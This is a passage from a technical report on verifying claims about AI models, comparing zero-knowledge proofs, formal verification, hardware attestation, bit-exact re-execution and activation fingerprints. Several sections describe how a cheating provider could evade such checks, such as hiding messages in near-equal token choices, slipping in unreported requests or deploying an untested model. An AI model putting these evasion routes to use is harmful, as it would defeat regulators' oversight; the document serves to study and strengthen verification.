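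The theorems also cover only a conversation in which the verifier sends random challenges, so they would not rule out a Fiat–Shamir fault like Solana's. Succinct models a cheating prover as a series of responses, each of which can depend only on the challenges sent so far.

### From the paper to the running code

FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and the code that runs. Its developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. But Pogorelec reports that the developers don't guarantee that the three versions match, and that someone has to compare the Lean statements with the intended claims by hand.

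The software includes two verifiers. One, written in Lean, is slow but has been proved to accept only statements the soundness theorem covers. The other, written in C++, is for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but the C++ version could still be missing a check, because only a forged proof that fails that check would reveal the omission. For an important or disputed claim, a regulator should run the Lean verifier as well.

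No part of the prover has been formally verified. This doesn't endanger soundness, since a cheating developer would write its own prover. But an error in the prover could still leak the weights or prevent an honest developer from proving a true claim.

Public claims about formal verification can also be wrong. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified all 62 core processor instructions of its zkVM SP1 Hypercube. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) found complete and correct proofs for only 51. Those proofs covered 40 of the 41 arithmetic instructions and 7 of the 10 that control the order of execution, but only 4 of the 11 that access memory.

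One theorem assumed that the same flag was both 0 and 1, which never happens, so the theorem was true but proved nothing about the instruction. Others compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one byte. The proofs for all six of these smaller loads also depended on an unfinished step, and three instructions had no theorem at all.

A standard set of processor tests found another bug, in a jump instruction. It made the prover crash on some valid programs but didn't allow false proofs, and Succinct fixed it. Even 62 correct theorems would have covered only single steps, because the verification assumed that the steps fit together and that memory keeps its contents.

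In zkSecurity's audit of Orchard, a Lean proof covers the entire circuit for hidden payments. But the auditors translated the circuit into Lean by hand with the help of AI, so they could have verified a slightly different circuit. In one case the translation concealed a flaw. A hash component in the original code is unsound for empty messages, but the AI-written version required every message to have at least one part. Orchard never hashes empty messages, so its payments were not at risk, but another program that uses the component might be.

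Newer projects extract the constraints automatically. *sp1 clean native* includes a proof that the constraints in Lean are exactly those that SP1's code produces. Axiom extracted circuits for the hash functions Keccak and SHA-2 and proved that they match reference specifications, which rules out missing constraints. Both results still depend on the specifications and some of the tools being correct.

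The proof checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked because of a bug in a function that cuts up text. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks the logic, and the developers have fixed the function.

AI may make it practical to verify the running code directly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. For FlashProve, the most useful theorem of this kind would be that the compiled C++ verifier never accepts a proof that the Lean verifier rejects.

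## What ties a committed value to the real model, and what are the alternatives to a proof?

Suppose the software is correct and nobody has broken the curve. A developer proves that its committed training figure is at most 10^25 operations and that its committed model passed a safety test. The regulator can still be badly misinformed, for any of these reasons:

- The figure is false. The developer used more compute than it committed to.
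- The developer deploys a different model. It committed to a cautious version for the test and serves customers another one.
- There is an undeclared model. The developer trained it in another data centre and never published a commitment to it.

Proving a random sample of replies helps with the deployed model, but the sample can include only replies the regulator knows about. If a developer uses another model internally for its own research, the regulator has no replies from that model to check.

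A proof about training can help rule out a false figure by showing that the figure follows from a committed record of the run. The regulator then also needs evidence that this record matches what the machines did.

No proof can reveal an undeclared model, because every proof is about a commitment and an undeclared model has none. Someone has to look for it by other means, such as counting chips. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, that when people run a downloaded model on their own machines, there is no shared monitoring and only control over the hardware remains.

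### How an age check gets a trusted birth date

Digital age checks avoid the problem of the false figure because a government has vouched for the hidden number before anyone proves anything about it. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) describes a method for these checks, which Google's proof library Longfellow uses.

1. A government office signs a digital identity document that contains the person's birth date. The signature scheme is ECDSA, which many issuers already use.
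2. A website asks whether the person is over 18.
3. The phone proves that it holds a document with a valid government signature and that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago. The document and the signature are the witness, so the website sees neither.
4. The phone's secure element, a tamper-resistant chip, takes part in every check. A copy of the document on another phone is therefore useless.

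A developer can commit to an invented compute figure because, unlike the birth date in an age proof, the figure doesn't need anyone else's signature.

Proving the signature takes 60 milliseconds, and a complete check takes about 1.2 seconds on a phone. Earlier systems for standard signatures took between one and three minutes and needed a trusted setup. Frigo and shelat avoided a trusted setup because it seemed impossible to organise a ceremony involving every issuer, such as every American state that issues driving licences. They kept ECDSA because issuers were unwilling or unable to replace their signing hardware. The proof combines sum-check with commitments based on hash functions. It handles the signature and the SHA-256 hashes in two different fields because hashes are almost ten times faster to prove in a binary field. A random checksum shows that both parts use the same data.

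In September 2026, Google gave the library to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe. Shelat (2026), in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation*, hopes that it will become a "quantum-safe standard" for digital identity. The proof, which relies on a hash function, fits that description, but the ECDSA signature inside it does not. Someone who could compute discrete logarithms could forge a government signature on any birth date and then produce a valid proof about the forged document.

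The European Union is introducing such checks now. EU rules encourage member states to build such privacy techniques into their digital identity wallets, according to Google's *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*. The EU also has a separate age verification app, which can derive a proof of age from a passport or identity card. The European Commission lists Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain as preparing national versions. In *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026), it asks all member states to make the app available by the end of 2026. Digital rights groups warn that the wallet's safeguards aren't ready and that it could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

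A government signature doesn't show who is holding the phone. A parent can unlock it and hand it to a child, much as a developer can get one model approved and deploy another.

### Who could sign for a model?

A signed compute figure would need less cryptography than an age check. The developer opens its commitment C to a trusted signer, which compares the figure with its own records, checks that g^v h^r equals C, and signs C together with the model's name. The developer then publishes C, the signature and the 672-byte Bulletproof. In an age check, the proof has to hide the signature, because websites could otherwise use it to recognise the same person again. A developer doesn't want to be anonymous, so anyone can check the signature directly.

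Cloud providers are obvious candidates to vouch for a compute figure, since they bill for computing time. Ansari cites a proposal by Lennart Heim and others that providers should keep records, verify claims and enforce rules for regulators. A bill can establish an upper bound. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so two million hours on H100s can't amount to more than 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is under the European threshold of 10^25. With 8-bit numbers the limit doubles, so the bill alone can't show that the total is under the threshold. The main weakness is that a provider may not be independent of the developer. Google, for example, trains its own models in its own data centres, so it would be vouching for its own figure.

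Alternatively, each chip could count its operations and sign a Pedersen commitment to the count. The regulator would then multiply these commitments to get a commitment to the total for the whole run. This would require new features in the chips and a manufacturer that everyone trusts.

Inspectors can read the training logs, question the engineers and compare the committed value with electricity bills. They can vouch for almost any claim, including ones that no program can check, but they have to see the secrets.

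Network monitors, such as the cable devices in the plan for whole training runs, record what the machines actually sent. They can sign this record, but someone must match the traffic to the declared computation to establish what it means.

Each signer can vouch only for what it observed. A developer that splits a run between two cloud providers could show the regulator one signature and not disclose the rest of the run. The regulator therefore needs a register of large computing clusters to know how many signatures to expect.

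Compute used after training is even harder to verify. Ansari notes that existing thresholds ignore it, although a developer can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each answer. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) stress in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a proof of correct inference does not show how much computation the provider used, so a regulator can't use such proofs to measure this compute.

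### Secure hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can run software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. In a process called attestation, the processor hashes the software when it starts and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. To support a claim about a model's reply, the signed message would contain hashes of the serving software, the weights, the prompt and the reply. The customer would check the signature and compare the hash of the weights with the developer's commitment.

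The chip runs the ordinary floating-point model at close to its normal speed, and the weights stay in the protected area. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the signature also shows that a real chip ran the computation.

The customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys, the chip's firmware and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. This trust is hard to justify when the customer suspects the machine's owner of cheating, because the owner can take the machine apart in a laboratory. An owner who extracted one key could sign false statements about any model.

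Song also objects that attestation is tied to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to TPUs, Google's own AI chips, but this seems out of date. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a Google system from November 2025 in which TPU servers receive their credentials only after passing attestation. However, Google compares the servers with its own internal reference values, so the check provides assurance to Google rather than to its customers.

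Ansari expects attested inference to be feasible within two to three years. The protected machines are already on sale, but none of the four large providers in the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offers attested replies through its ordinary interface. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology.

### Running the model again

A trusted party that has the weights can repeat the calculation and compare the results. The usual objection is that honest repetitions differ slightly, because GPU rounding can vary between runs, as it does in training. An auditor then has to accept approximate matches, and a cheating provider can exploit that tolerance, for example by encoding secret messages in its choice of near-equal tokens or by running an unreported request alongside the declared ones.

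*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the differences are mostly not random. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran several families of language models on unmodified serving software, typically with texts of 10,000 tokens. The results matched to the last bit whenever the chip type, software versions, number format, batch size and way of splitting the model across chips were the same. Two A100s in different data centres gave identical results. The only random results came from software for certain compressed models, because its parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish.

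Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service runs. Only the batch size, the number of requests processed together, keeps changing, so the provider has to record one extra integer each time the model runs. Earlier methods forced the GPU to give the same result for every batch size, and one of them reduced throughput by about 20%. The contents of the other requests in a batch never affected the result, so a checker can replace them with dummy text and doesn't have to see other customers' conversations.

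The checker doesn't need the same chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs. Part of the program is a 4 GB table of every result the GPU's exponential function can give. Most tests covered single parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, but one covered a full pass through all 36 layers. Such a program is far slower than a GPU, but it would let a country check calculations from chips it can't buy.

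Cankaya concludes that exact matching leaves a provider no plausible excuse for a deviation. This is true of deviations in the results, but the results don't always reveal the batch size. Processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens gave the same result at every batch size, and generating replies sometimes gave the same result at neighbouring sizes, such as 4 and 5. In those cases, the results would not show that the provider had included an extra request without reporting it.

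Re-execution checks the floating-point model that customers use, so it avoids the failed proofs that FlashProve's integer version can cause for honest providers. Song points out that such failures are also a privacy problem. Whether the proof succeeds depends on hidden values inside the model, so someone who sees enough failures learns something about those values.

Re-execution requires giving up some secrecy, because the checker needs the weights, the hidden prompts and any random seeds. An ordinary customer of a closed model will never get these, but a regulator might.

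### Checking activations and outputs

Approximate checks take less computation than proofs and are often enough to catch a substituted model. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records a short fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. The method uses only the largest values in the last layer, because rounding affects small values much more.

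Suppose the two largest values are 7 at position 2 and 4 at position 5. The provider stores the line through these two points, 9 − x, as the numbers 9 and −1, without storing the positions. The checker runs the model on the finished text, finds the largest values again at positions 2 and 5, and compares them with 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 − 5 = 4. Values such as 7.01 and 3.99 would pass. A different model would probably have its largest values elsewhere, where the line gives unrelated numbers. The real method does the same with more points and a polynomial of higher degree.

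A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a reply of 360 tokens needs about 3 KB. A FlashProve proof for one request is about 6,000 times as large. Checking is up to 100 times faster than writing the reply because the checker processes the whole text in one pass. In tests on three models with thousands of replies, the method caught every changed model, prompt and number format and raised no false alarms. Those tests cover only the changes that Ong and colleagues tried, and don't prove that a determined cheater can't imitate the fingerprint. The checker needs the weights here too.

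*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for users to test a provider without running the model themselves. The user hides three test tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt and compares the model's scores for them with a table that a trusted party calculated in advance. On the paper's distance measure, honest runs differed by less than 11, while a single step of fine-tuning moved the scores by at least 471. With a prompt of 100 tokens, a provider that guesses the three positions is right about once in 177,000 attempts.

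The three tokens add almost no overhead, but the method requires the provider to process prompts it can't read, which is very slow. It also assumes that the weights are public, so it suits people who rent computers to run an open model, but not a regulator checking a model whose weights are secret.

### Comparing the methods

Direct inspection needs no special computation. An inspector can visit the data centre, copy a hash from the running servers, count the chips and read the logs. Inspection is also the only method in the table that can find an undeclared model, provided the inspectors are allowed to go anywhere. But it only covers what is there on the day of the visit, and the provider can change the model afterwards.

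| Method | Overhead | What must be trusted | What is revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | about 71 to 93 times the prefill time of the requests proved, according to Song | the cryptography and the verifier software | architecture, prompt and reply |
| Secure hardware | small; the model runs at close to normal speed | the manufacturer's keys, the firmware and the chip's physical protection | hashes of the software and the model |
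| Exact re-execution | one recorded integer per model run; the checker repeats each sampled request | the checker's discretion and its copy of the software | weights, prompts and seeds, to the checker |
| Activation fingerprints (TOPLOC) | 258 bytes per 32 tokens; checking up to 100 times faster than writing | the checker's discretion, and the absence of a way to imitate fingerprints | weights and prompts, to the checker |
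| Hidden test tokens | three extra tokens, plus slow encrypted processing | whoever calculated the reference table, and the encryption | scores for every token, to the user; the weights are already public |
| Direct inspection | staff time | the inspectors' honesty and skill | whatever the inspectors see, possibly everything |

Sampling reduces the computation needed by every method that checks individual replies, and all these methods need the same number of checks for a given chance of detection. For the same sample, re-execution would need a small fraction of FlashProve's GPU time.

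A provider could also combine the methods, attesting every reply with secure hardware and proving a few of them in zero knowledge, so that a stolen hardware key would not be enough to cheat unnoticed.

### The September 2026 rating

Ansari's taxonomy covers twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. It finds that fifteen of them rest on technology that large providers already use. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference are not among the fifteen. Ansari rates them as requiring research, a category for methods that are roughly five to ten years away, and gives three reasons:

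- Researchers had demonstrated proofs only for small models.
- Proofs for the largest models took far too long to be commercially viable.
- None of the providers surveyed offered them as a product.

The taxonomy appeared on 10 September, two months before FlashProve, which has removed the reason concerning model size.

Cost is still an objection to proving every reply of a large service, but not to proving a small sample. There is still no product, since FlashProve is a prototype. The next category up on Ansari's scale is for technology that exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling. That now seems the better rating for short texts, but not for long ones.

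Ansari also rates the twenty methods against different adversaries. None is adequate against a state that runs its own models, and only three are partly effective: attestation, signed tool calls and limits on the number of requests. Zero-knowledge proofs fail this test because no provider sells them, not because a state could forge them. A finished product should therefore do better than attestation, which a state could defeat by obtaining a manufacturer's keys. It still would not cover models that the state never declared.

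### Parties that trust no common hardware

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that agreement between states on limits to AI may depend on whether they can check each other's compliance. Trust in the hardware is a serious obstacle. If an American company makes the chips, China has reason to fear that the American government can obtain the signing keys, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Re-execution doesn't solve the problem by itself, because neither country wants to give the other its best model.

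A zero-knowledge proof avoids both difficulties, because each country can write its own verifier, run it on its own computers and check the other's proofs without seeing the weights. This is the best argument for accepting the overhead, and it also applies to a customer who has no legal power to inspect a provider.

But the proof replaces only part of the trusted hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a design in which taps on the network cables record what the machines send and receive, and a checker later examines random samples of the records. The preferred plan is to re-run the samples in rooms with no outside connection, where small, simple devices compare the results and control what information leaves. Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup, in case they mature enough to become the better choice. Both plans rely on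 the taps, so the two countries would have to agree on at least one kind of device anyway. If they can, agreeing on a sealed room as well may not be much harder.

The case for checks that take less computation than a proof is even stronger within one country. A regulator can demand the weights, send inspectors and fine a company that lies, and it doesn't need to catch every false reply. Cankaya's work addresses covert adversaries, who cheat only if they don't expect to be caught. Re-running 1% of requests on ordinary GPUs takes roughly 1% of the original computation, works for long texts and checks the model that customers use. If the developer accepts a checker who can see its weights, a zero-knowledge proof of the same replies adds little except more computation.
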